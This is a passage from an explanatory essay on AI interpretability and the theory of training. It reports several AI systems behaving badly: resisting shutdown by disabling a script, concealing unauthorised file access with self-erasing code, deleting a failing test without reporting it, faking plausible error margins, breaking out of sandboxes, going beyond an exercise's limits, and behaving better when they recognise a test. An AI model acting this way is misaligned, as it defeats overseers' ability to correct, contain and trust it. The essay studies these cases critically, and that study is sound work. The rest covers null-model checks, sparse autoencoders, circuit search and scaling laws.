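Its own example concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that sometimes resisted being switched off. Researchers gave the model maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even after they had asked it to let the shutdown happen. This looked like an instinct for self-preservation. But the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. The researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence. The model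 then always complied, and they investigated no further.

The researchers understood the behaviour in the sense that matters here, because they had explained it well enough to change it on purpose. They did this without looking at the model's activations, but they depended on its written reasoning being informative.

Some people think the new approach gives up too much. A commenter under the post argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work that way. The team granted that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that its own members disagree about how much of it to do, but it thinks researchers already do plenty because they enjoy it. The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that the approach mixes two conflicting aims: "Either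 commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." This objection is weaker when the metric is whether researchers can predict what a model will do, since anyone who improves that score has learned something about the model. It applies more to tasks like spotting harmful requests, where a probe can succeed without teaching its builders anything about how the model works.

### Judging a system by its reliability

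The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil* with Arvind Narayanan, makes a related argument that does not depend on interpretability. He rejects the "fallacy of inscrutability", his term for the idea that people cannot trust a system until they understand how it works inside. People judge most technologies by whether they work reliably, as patients long did with aspirin.

Reliability has the advantage that testers can measure it. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If a system does, testers can be fairly confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million clean trials. This is expensive, but an AI company can run a model millions of times far more cheaply than a drug company can recruit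 patients.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Kapoor's argument is strong for systems that sort photographs or transcribe speech, which behave the same way in tests as in use. It is weaker for models that can tell when they are being tested, because they could behave differently in real use even after a million trials without a failure.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic ran into this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent on the company's existing tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern that represented being tested, bad behaviour appeared in roughly 8 per cent of cases.

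This episode supports both sides. Behavioural tests alone had given a false result, so it was worth looking inside the network. But the researchers repaired the test with one crude pattern, without explaining how the rest of the network worked. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, also concluded that simple steering had done better here than more complex methods. The 8 per cent is not the true rate either, because the steering removed only part of the problem.

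Later models are better at recognising when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) described cases in which a model taking a web-search test worked out which test it was and decrypted the answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the forum user peralice put Anthropic's newest public model in a setting that tempted it to cheat, with and without an added sentence saying that this was a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

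| Model | Runs with a shortcut, no added sentence | Runs with a shortcut, added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Someone who saw only the 7 per cent figure would underestimate Fable 5.2's rate of cheating in this setting by a factor of about five. peralice did the work in a couple of days, in one artificial setting, and calls it very tentative. The added sentence was much more explicit than any clue a model would normally have.

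Awareness of this sort also makes improved test results hard to interpret. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off environment), and most of the scenarios could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Some of the improvement may be real and some may come from that suspicion, and we can't tell from the percentages how much is due to each.

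Other companies have the same difficulty. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and was better in some tests at evading people who monitor its written reasoning. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has said models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic also warned that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which would make it look safer than it is.

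### What Anthropic found inside Claude Mythos Preview

A system card is a company's report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, devoted about 30 pages to the model's internals. Anthropic had decided not to release the model generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, probes, steering and a newer tool called an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how to train one. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close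 to the original, so the description has to carry information about it, but training doesn't directly require the description to be true.

These tools detected things that did not appear in the model's written output. The episodes below come from training or from early versions of the model.

| What the model did | What it wrote | What its activations suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Used macros (small automated scripts) against instructions, and added a label stating that it had not | Nothing about anyone checking the work | A trick to mislead whoever marked the task |
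| Gave itself access to files it had no permission to edit, with code that erased itself afterwards | The erasing would keep later file comparisons clean | Concealment, described as a "cleanup to avoid detection" |
| Broke a working test while fixing others, then deleted the test file and did not report it | Removing a file is different from modifying one | Worry about a penalty for deleting tests |

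The written explanation for the self-erasing code was plausible enough that someone who read only the text could have accepted it. In another episode, the written reasoning was enough to reveal the problem. The model came across an answer it was not supposed to see, used it, and wrote that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

Anthropic also measured how often the model showed awareness that its safety tests were tests. It divided the test conversations into turns, left out those that mentioned testing openly, and found no sign of awareness in 83 per cent of the rest. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous and 7.6 per cent showed awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on the card, reports that the awareness appeared only in the model's activations in 6.5 per cent of turns, only in its words in 0.8 per cent, and in both in 0.3 per cent. Someone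 reading only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns that showed awareness.

The same figures are also evidence against the tool. The model mentioned being tested in 1.1 per cent of turns, and the verbalizer detected awareness in only about a quarter of those. The researchers applied it at a single point just before each reply, so it may have missed suspicion that arose later. Still, a tool that misses most of the cases people can confirm from the text probably misses some unspoken ones too. It did give sensible results on ordinary work, flagging only seven of about 2,700 turns of coding by Anthropic's staff.

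To find out whether this awareness affected the model's behavior, the researchers suppressed patterns inside the model connected with being tested or watched. The model became moderately more willing to help people misuse it, and slightly more willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Deception and attempts to gain power hardly changed. To check whether suppressing any pattern would have the same effect, the researchers repeated the experiment with unrelated ones, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Even with the test-related patterns suppressed, the model behaved better than Anthropic's previous models did with nothing suppressed.

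Anthropic acknowledged these tools' limits. The verbalizer may invent details, and the probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. In the episodes about markers and graders, nobody tested whether the hidden reasoning had caused the behaviour. The researchers also struggled to find anything inside the network that explained why training had made some kinds of misconduct more common. A text search of the training data for matching phrases or commands sometimes found the cause, which fits DeepMind's rule of trying the simplest method first.

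Steering also sometimes had the opposite effect from what you would probably predict if you knew only the patterns' names. When the researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched less for passwords it was not meant to have, because it more often noticed the danger and refused. Strengthening patterns for being peaceful or relaxed made it more likely to take destructive actions, apparently because it stopped to think less often.

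### The newest assessment

The system card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released with Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, is the latest to report this kind of examination. An AI investigator used interpretability tools to examine each test conversation, and an AI judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools had connected the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of conversations reached that score in Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The 43 per cent figure is not comparable with April's 7.6 per cent, which counted single turns and used a different standard.

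cheema complains that the card says little or nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. That is a serious gap. If awareness shaped a choice in 43 per cent of the conversations, a reader needs to know whether the model would have chosen worse without it. The experiment that suppressed the patterns in Mythos Preview was an attempt to answer exactly this.

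*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, points out that the evaluators are mostly from the same model family as the model they evaluate. Their agreement may therefore reflect only a shared assumption.

### Known and unknown problems

Partial understanding is most useful against a problem that people can already describe. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has some known fault, and they have a probe that would catch it nine times in ten. If the probe finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. The probe takes little compute, and using it requires no understanding of the rest of the network. But if the probe does not respond to that kind of fault, the chance stays at 10 per cent however often they run it.

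To monitor Mythos Preview's training, researchers chose a list of concepts in advance, including deception, cheating and awareness of tests, and flagged conversations in which the matching features were unusually active. They added other features that they happened to notice while reading individual cases. This monitoring would have missed a problem that was not on the list and that nobody happened to notice. Sparse autoencoders and verbalizers can reduce the number of unknown problems by revealing things nobody was looking for, but researchers cannot tell how many remain. Anthropic wrote that, without further progress, its methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems.

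Mythos 5 is an example of how much an assessment before release can leave unresolved. Anthropic published the model's system card in June 2026. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in 9 of its 43 runs of a hacking exercise the model had gone beyond what the exercise allowed, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had left the internet connected and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off. In its next system card, in September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from very low to low, because of what models had done in cybersecurity tests.

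## Do the explanations hold up under testing?

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. When they analysed the scan with a method common at the time, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the photographs. The method divides the brain into thousands of small blocks and tests each one. If 10,000 blocks contain only noise, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass. Researchers can prevent this by making the test stricter as the number of blocks grows, but the standard analysis did not include this correction.

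Maxime Méloux and colleagues applied the lesson to AI in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They use "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers analyze a system they know contains nothing relevant and still get an explanation. An easy way to make such a system is to give a neural network random parameters, so that it has the same architecture as a trained network but has learned nothing. Several research groups, including Méloux's own, had already obtained plausible explanations of random networks using probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches, and maps that highlight which parts of an input influenced the answer. The disagreement about how much researchers have explained is partly about how many published explanations are similarly spurious.

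### Probes on random networks

Méloux's team tested some well-known uses of probes. They took BERT, an older language model from Google, and trained a probe on each of its layers to tell whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Then they made 100 copies of BERT with fresh random parameters and trained probes on those too. The comparison gives a probability:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

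If 7 of the 100 random networks matched the trained one, p would be 8 ÷ 101, or about 0.08. Researchers usually want p below 0.05 before they rule out luck, so here they could not rule out that a network that had learned nothing would do as well.

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but they did not score significantly better than probes on the random copies on any layer. A random network scrambles the words of a review without erasing them, so a word like "awful" leaves some trace in the activations that a probe can learn to spot. The probes' success therefore shows that BERT's activations contain information about the review's sentiment, as a random network's do, but not that BERT had computed the sentiment. BERT may still have done so, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

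Probes that detected parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did better and beat the random copies in BERT's middle layers. The team also used a small open model, Pythia-160M, to repeat an experiment in which probes predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. Here the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each word. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, probably because nearby places turn up in similar texts. The trained model's final layers still beat the random ones by a clear margin, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contained, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

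### Autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Bristol, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They compared five versions of models from the Pythia family, which are transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

| Version | Word embeddings | Other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
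| Randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random |
| Untrained | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New random numbers every time a word appears | Learned |

In the control, the model gets a different input each time the same word appears, so the researchers expected an autoencoder to find nothing anyone could describe.

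The researchers trained separate autoencoders on the layers of each version, using 100 million words and pieces of words, and picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A language model read examples of text that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. The researchers then marked words in other passages, only some of which activated the feature, and asked the language model to use the description to identify those that did. The features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, and much better than those from the control. The usual measures of an autoencoder's quality were also broadly similar for random and trained networks.

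The features themselves differed between trained and random networks. One from a fully randomised network fired on "Stark" in Starkville, in Tony Stark and in the name of a lighting company. The language model described it as nouns for people or bodies with authority over something, which missed the shared word. The activity of features like this is usually easy to describe because they respond to a single word. Heap's team measured how many different words each feature responded to. In trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they were becoming more abstract, but in random networks they did not. This measure therefore distinguished trained networks from random ones, while the scores that researchers normally report did not.

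Heap and colleagues concluded only that a high average score does not prove that an autoencoder has found something the network learned in training. They said they were not claiming that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They suspected that text itself is a mixture of many rare concepts, and that a random network preserves or even strengthens this structure, but they left the cause open.

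Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They first tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They mixed 3,200 invented features into the activations of 100 simulated neurons, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the best design recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, the best design recovered 99.9 per cent, so the method can work in favourable conditions. The other three still failed, although they rebuilt the activations fairly well.

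Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders, trained on real language models, with ones whose patterns had to stay close to a random starting point. The constrained ones scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan while still having Parisians speak French. These similar scores are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they seem, because training could still turn each pattern by up to 37 degrees, enough to learn something. Autoencoders with completely fixed random patterns did worse, explaining 58 per cent of the variation in activations, compared with 85 per cent for a fully trained one. The researchers call their results a critique of how autoencoders are evaluated, not a rejection of the method.

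### When several explanations fit

Comparing a trained network with random ones rules out explanations that fit even networks that have learned nothing. It does not help choose between several explanations that fit the trained network equally well. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, meaning that collecting more of the same evidence cannot single out one answer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very small example. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Neurons A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. One person explains the network by saying that the input passes through A and that B is irrelevant, and another says the reverse. The first two rows of this table cover every possible input.

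| Test | Real network | Explanation "only A" | Explanation "only B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, with A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 0, with B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both explanations are right on every possible input, so running the network more often will never settle the dispute. They are also equally simple, because each uses one neuron and the two neurons are interchangeable. Forcing the neurons to values they would not otherwise take settles the dispute, because each explanation then fails in one row and only the account that includes both neurons is correct in every row.

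The mistake would matter to an engineer who switched off A to stop the output, because B would still produce it. Similarly, when researchers remove one part of a language model, later layers sometimes compensate, which they call the hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads.

Real networks are too big for anyone to list every explanation, so Méloux and three co-authors listed them for tiny ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), they trained small networks on logical functions such as exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. They used the field's two main strategies. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what it computes. The other is to start from an algorithm a person might write and look for it inside the network.

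Neither strategy gave a unique answer. A single XOR network contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and there were 159 perfect ways to match algorithms to its internal parts. Even the algorithm can vary, because there are different ways to compute whether exactly one of two statements is true. A network could check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. It could also check whether the first is true without the second, and then whether the second is true without the first. Both methods give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. Larger networks had more explanations, and preferring simple ones still left more than one.

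These networks were tiny, and XOR is so simple that there are many ways to compute it. There might be fewer ways to do a language model's task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, November 2026) looked for the same problem in real language models. An example in Cammarata's essay on neurons prompted the study. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but when researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons made little difference. The experiment shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are needed or whether others would have done as well.

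Yavuz wrote 20 riddles of this kind, in which the model has to find one answer to reach another, and tested three smaller models on the 10 or 11 that each could solve, 32 cases in all. For each riddle he selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had on the easier half of the question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. In 28 of the 32 cases, the model then preferred the halfway answer, Simba in this example. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never had this effect. Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, he could test them all. A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer, and sometimes one was. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

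Yavuz tested models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the model in Cammarata's example, and did not test Cammarata's neurons. He also judged the separate groups by which answer the model preferred, without checking what it wrote. Even so, it would be wrong to treat a group found this way as the place where a model stores an answer unless someone has looked for other groups that have the same effect.

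Some researchers believe that a network runs one particular algorithm, which they are trying to discover. Others think an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the network, so several can be good at once. Méloux's team prefer the second view, and they point out that the first requires evidence that singles out one algorithm. On the second view, rival explanations are not a problem as long as they agree about what a desired change to the network would do.

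### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Searching for rival explanations by testing every combination of neurons soon becomes impossible. A set of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need 40 trillion years. Even GPT-2 XL has about 300,000 neurons.

No search method can always avoid most of this work, given a standard assumption, as Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. One task they study is to find a circuit with at most a given number of neurons that produces the same output as the full network on a given input. Many versions of this task are NP-hard. For such problems, nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, and nearly all computer scientists believe that none exists. The task remains hard for networks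 with few layers, and for many versions even an approximate answer is hard to find.

These worst-case results show that some networks would defeat any fast method, but the networks companies train may not be among them. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also NP-hard, yet mathematicians have done it for tens of thousands of cities, because the maps people care about have structure that a good program can exploit. Trained networks may have such structure too, and if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, researchers could use that to guide the search.

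Adolfi and colleagues chose worst-case analysis because people do not yet know enough about trained networks to say which shortcuts are safe. They also point to experiments in which existing search methods returned circuits that did not reproduce the network's behaviour, as we would expect if the problem were hard in practice.

They also proved that some less demanding tasks are easy. One is to find a circuit that works and one neuron whose removal breaks it, even if other neurons in the circuit are unnecessary. Suppose a network has 1,024 neurons, listed in any order. The full list reproduces the answer and an empty list does not. An engineer tests the first 512, then tries a shorter list if they work or a longer one if they don't, halving the range each time. After ten tests, the engineer has a number k such that the first k neurons work and the first k − 1 fail, so removing neuron k breaks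 the circuit. The circuit may include hundreds of useless neurons, which makes it a poor description of how the network works, but knowing one reliable way to break it may be enough for someone who only wants to change the network's behaviour.

### Standards for a correct explanation

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede that the field's methods need both conceptual and practical improvements before they can deliver many of their hoped-for benefits. Neel Nanda and staff of Anthropic and Goodfire were among the 29 people who wrote the paper. They divide reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal. They judge understanding by whether it lets people predict what the network will do, so a description of a feature remains a hypothesis until someone tests it.

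Méloux's team propose four kinds of check, most of which other sciences already use.

The test that takes the least compute is to compare a finding with a null model, a version of the network in which the supposed mechanism cannot exist. Twenty random networks, which need no training, are enough for a p-value as low as 1/21, just under 0.05. The right null model depends on the question. Researchers can use a fully random network to test whether training matters at all, or one that keeps its trained word embeddings to test whether the later layers add anything.

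Intervention means changing the part of a model thought to produce an output and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The result can depend on how the part is changed. In another experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons that helped a small model answer multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when he gave the 12 neurons the values they had on questions about other countries, the model answered just as well. Their activity hardly varied from question to question, so although zeroing them had an effect, he found no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

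An explanation should also hold for inputs that nobody used to find it. The groups of neurons that Yavuz found for his riddles had similar effects when he rephrased the riddle, but much weaker effects on other riddles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scored language models' descriptions of single parameters on fresh text, and measured how much the scores depended on the choice of text. In models trained to have few active connections, about 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between parameters. In an ordinary model, barely half did, and the rest came from the choice of text. Explanations may therefore be easier to check if engineers design networks for that purpose, as Bryon Aragam recommends.

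The remaining check is to state how uncertain the explanation is. Researchers should repeat the analysis with different data and settings, say how well their best explanation fits, and report any others that fit equally well. Brain scientists learned the need for this when different groups analysed the same data to answer the same question and got different results. Méloux's team does not ask for any of this in exploratory work, which is supposed to produce hypotheses. The team's rules also cannot stop researchers from choosing a question that suits a favourite explanation, so the team asks only that they report the choice so readers can take it into account.

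### Which findings have passed

Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas is among the strongest explanations. By swapping one set of features for another, the researchers could make the model answer "Constantinople". Careless damage to the network would be very unlikely to produce the capital of an empire that the prompt did not mention. Arora and colleagues independently traced a similar question in other models, using neurons instead of features, and also found a step for the state that they could change to alter the answer. The two teams disagree about which parts of a model are best to study but agree on the order of the steps, which suggests that rival explanations may differ more in their details than in their main steps. However, Anthropic did not rule out that other parts of the model could do the same job.

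Steering a model with a single feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, changes the model's behavior as the feature's description predicts. The average interpretability scores that made autoencoders popular do not hold up as evidence, because features from random networks can score about as well. Those scores are still useful for comparing descriptions of the same feature.

The newer claims about neurons have passed some of the checks. Tigges and colleagues included a random comparison and a test of prediction, more than most early work on autoencoders did. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B is weaker because it depends on someone's judgement of what counts as one job.

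Anthropic's experiment on test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview included a comparison with unrelated patterns, which served as a kind of null model. This makes the result much more credible than steering alone would have. Researchers have not yet shown, for any of these findings, that their explanation is the only one that fits.

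## How much theory predicts about training

Researchers who study the training process can mostly avoid the problem of rival explanations, because they study what training does on average rather than trying to explain any one network. Simon and colleagues hope for a theory they call learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that deal with motion and heat. They predict in their paper's title that it will come, although they think the mysteries of deep learning may have deepened.

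Larger models raise new questions and also supply evidence for answering them. For example, the growing similarity between networks of different designs became visible only once companies had built very large ones. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems and expect theorists to solve them within a decade. How plausible that is depends on what theorists can already calculate.

### Scaling laws

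The best-known regularity in training relates a language model's loss to the resources spent on it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next, averaged over a large body of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when the size of the model and the amount of data are well matched, the loss L depends on the compute C:

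L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days, and one petaflop-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop-day of training and 2.37 for ten. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of about 11 per cent. The probability the model typically assigns to the right next word rises from about 7 to about 9 per cent. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

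Loss falls as a power law in both parameters and data, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent if there is enough data, and a model eight times as large needs roughly five times the data. Kaplan and colleagues found that these trends held over more than six orders of magnitude.

Forecasts from such laws can be very accurate. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the project's open models, describes a forecast that the team registered in advance for a model with 25 billion parameters. The forecast came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than training the model.

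Researchers can predict the loss by fitting curves to measurements, but Simon and colleagues admit that nobody knows why it follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Theorists have proposed explanations based on the geometry of the data, on superposition, and on the mix of common and rare skills that a task requires. None of these explanations lets them reliably calculate the exponent beforehand for a realistic network. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, an essay by a researcher in the field, argues that such a calculation would be impressive because the exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the learning rule, so a theory that got it right would probably be right about all three.

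*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) showed that extra compute helps unevenly across fields of knowledge, varieties of English and kinds of risky behaviour. Two models with the same average loss may therefore have different strengths.

### Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

Companies can typically train a model of the largest size only once, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes, so they cannot try several learning rates on it and keep the best. They would like to tune a small model and copy its settings, but with the standard set-up this often fails. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold as the network's width (the number of neurons in a layer) grew from 256 to 8,192.

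A very simple network with one input, one output and n neurons in between shows why. Each neuron passes on whatever it receives, with an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v. For an input of 1, the output is the sum of u × v over all the neurons. In the standard set-up, the u's start at a size of about 1 and the v's at about 1/√n, with random signs, so the output starts at a size of about 1. A training step moves each v by θ times its u, and each u by θ times its v, where θ depends on the error and the learning rate. Moving the v's changes the output by θ times the sum of the u², which is about nθ. Moving the u's changes it by θ times the sum of the v², which is about θ.

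With 100 neurons, the first step changes the output by about 101θ, and with 10,000 neurons by about 10,001θ. A learning rate that works for the narrow network is therefore far too high for the wide one. Dividing the learning rate by n keeps this change from growing with n but creates another problem, shown in this table for 10,000 neurons.

| Set-up | Change in output from moving the v's | Change in output from moving the u's |
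|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10,000θ | θ |
| Standard, with the learning rate divided by n | θ | 0.0001θ |
| μP | θ | θ |

In the second row the first layer contributes almost nothing, so the network learns hardly any features. The scaling rule μP (maximal update parametrisation) avoids this by starting the v's at about 1/n, dividing their learning rate by n and multiplying the learning rate of the u's by n. Each layer then changes the output by about θ at any width, and the best learning rate for a narrow network stays close to the best for a wide one.

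*Tensor Programs V* tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training the larger model. This is the clearest case so far of theory saving AI developers money.

The rule has limits, some of which follow from the theory. The theory describes infinitely wide networks, so Simon and colleagues think it does not fully explain why μP works so well at ordinary widths. In 2022 the reason for the transfer was still a conjecture, and a proof came in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025). The settings that keep a small network from memorising its examples do not carry over to a larger one. In an experiment with image networks, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that μP worked well as long as the large model had about as many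 layers as the small one, but a much deeper model learned poorly, apparently because its learning rate was too high.

The length of training matters too. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the transfer works mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extended the approach to depth, the number of examples in each step and longer runs. Marin sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to the length of training raised to the power 0.3, so a run ten times as long gets half the rate. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* uses μP and a similar cube-root rule to set the peak learning rate for any width and length of training with no further tuning.

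### A network whose learning people can calculate

Nobody can solve the equations of training for most networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved them for deep linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). These networks have several layers, but their neurons only multiply and add, so they cannot return the larger of two numbers. Still, their loss stays flat for long periods during training and then drops suddenly, as it often does in ordinary networks.

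The solution splits the relation between inputs and outputs into independent components, each with a strength s. If a network is learning the properties of living things, the difference between plants and animals might be a strong component and the difference between robins and canaries a weak one. For each component, a network with two layers of weights has in effect one weight per layer, a and b, and it has learned the component fully when a × b = s. The learning rule changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). When both weights are close to zero, each gives the other almost no push, so nothing seems to happen. As they grow they speed each other up, and they slow down again as ab approaches s. If u stands for a × b and u₀ for its starting value, then

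u(t) = s·e^(2st) ÷ (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

Here t is the training time multiplied by the learning rate. The following table gives the share of each component that the network has learned when u₀ = 0.001.

| Time t | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong component (s = 4) | 1% | 43% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weak component (s = 1) | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 29% | 75% | 96% |

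The time the network takes to learn each component is roughly inversely proportional to the component's strength. Someone who knows the strengths can therefore calculate, before training starts, the order in which the network will learn the components and roughly when it will learn each one.

The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and carefully chosen starting weights, but Saxe and colleagues found that it was also a close approximation when the starting weights were small and random. It was a reasonable approximation for a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warned that this probably depends on the task. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have since solved various nonlinear cases, that each captures only part of what real networks do, and that nobody has a general framework.

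The solvable case suggests how a smooth scaling law might arise. *thoughts on learning mechanics* describes the idea that a large model's loss curve is the sum of many small jumps, each of which happens when the model abruptly learns one thing. If so, the total could be easy to forecast even though the individual jumps are not.

### Which abilities arrive, and when

People want a model for what it can do, but neither the scaling laws nor μP predicts which abilities a lower loss will bring. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people took the sudden appearance of these abilities as evidence that nobody could forecast them.

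In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might be a mirage caused by the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.1 per cent. At 70 per cent per digit it scores 3 per cent, and at 90 per cent it scores 35 per cent. The model's skill improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. This explains some of the jumps, but it is less help to anyone who needs to know when a model will start to get whole answers right.

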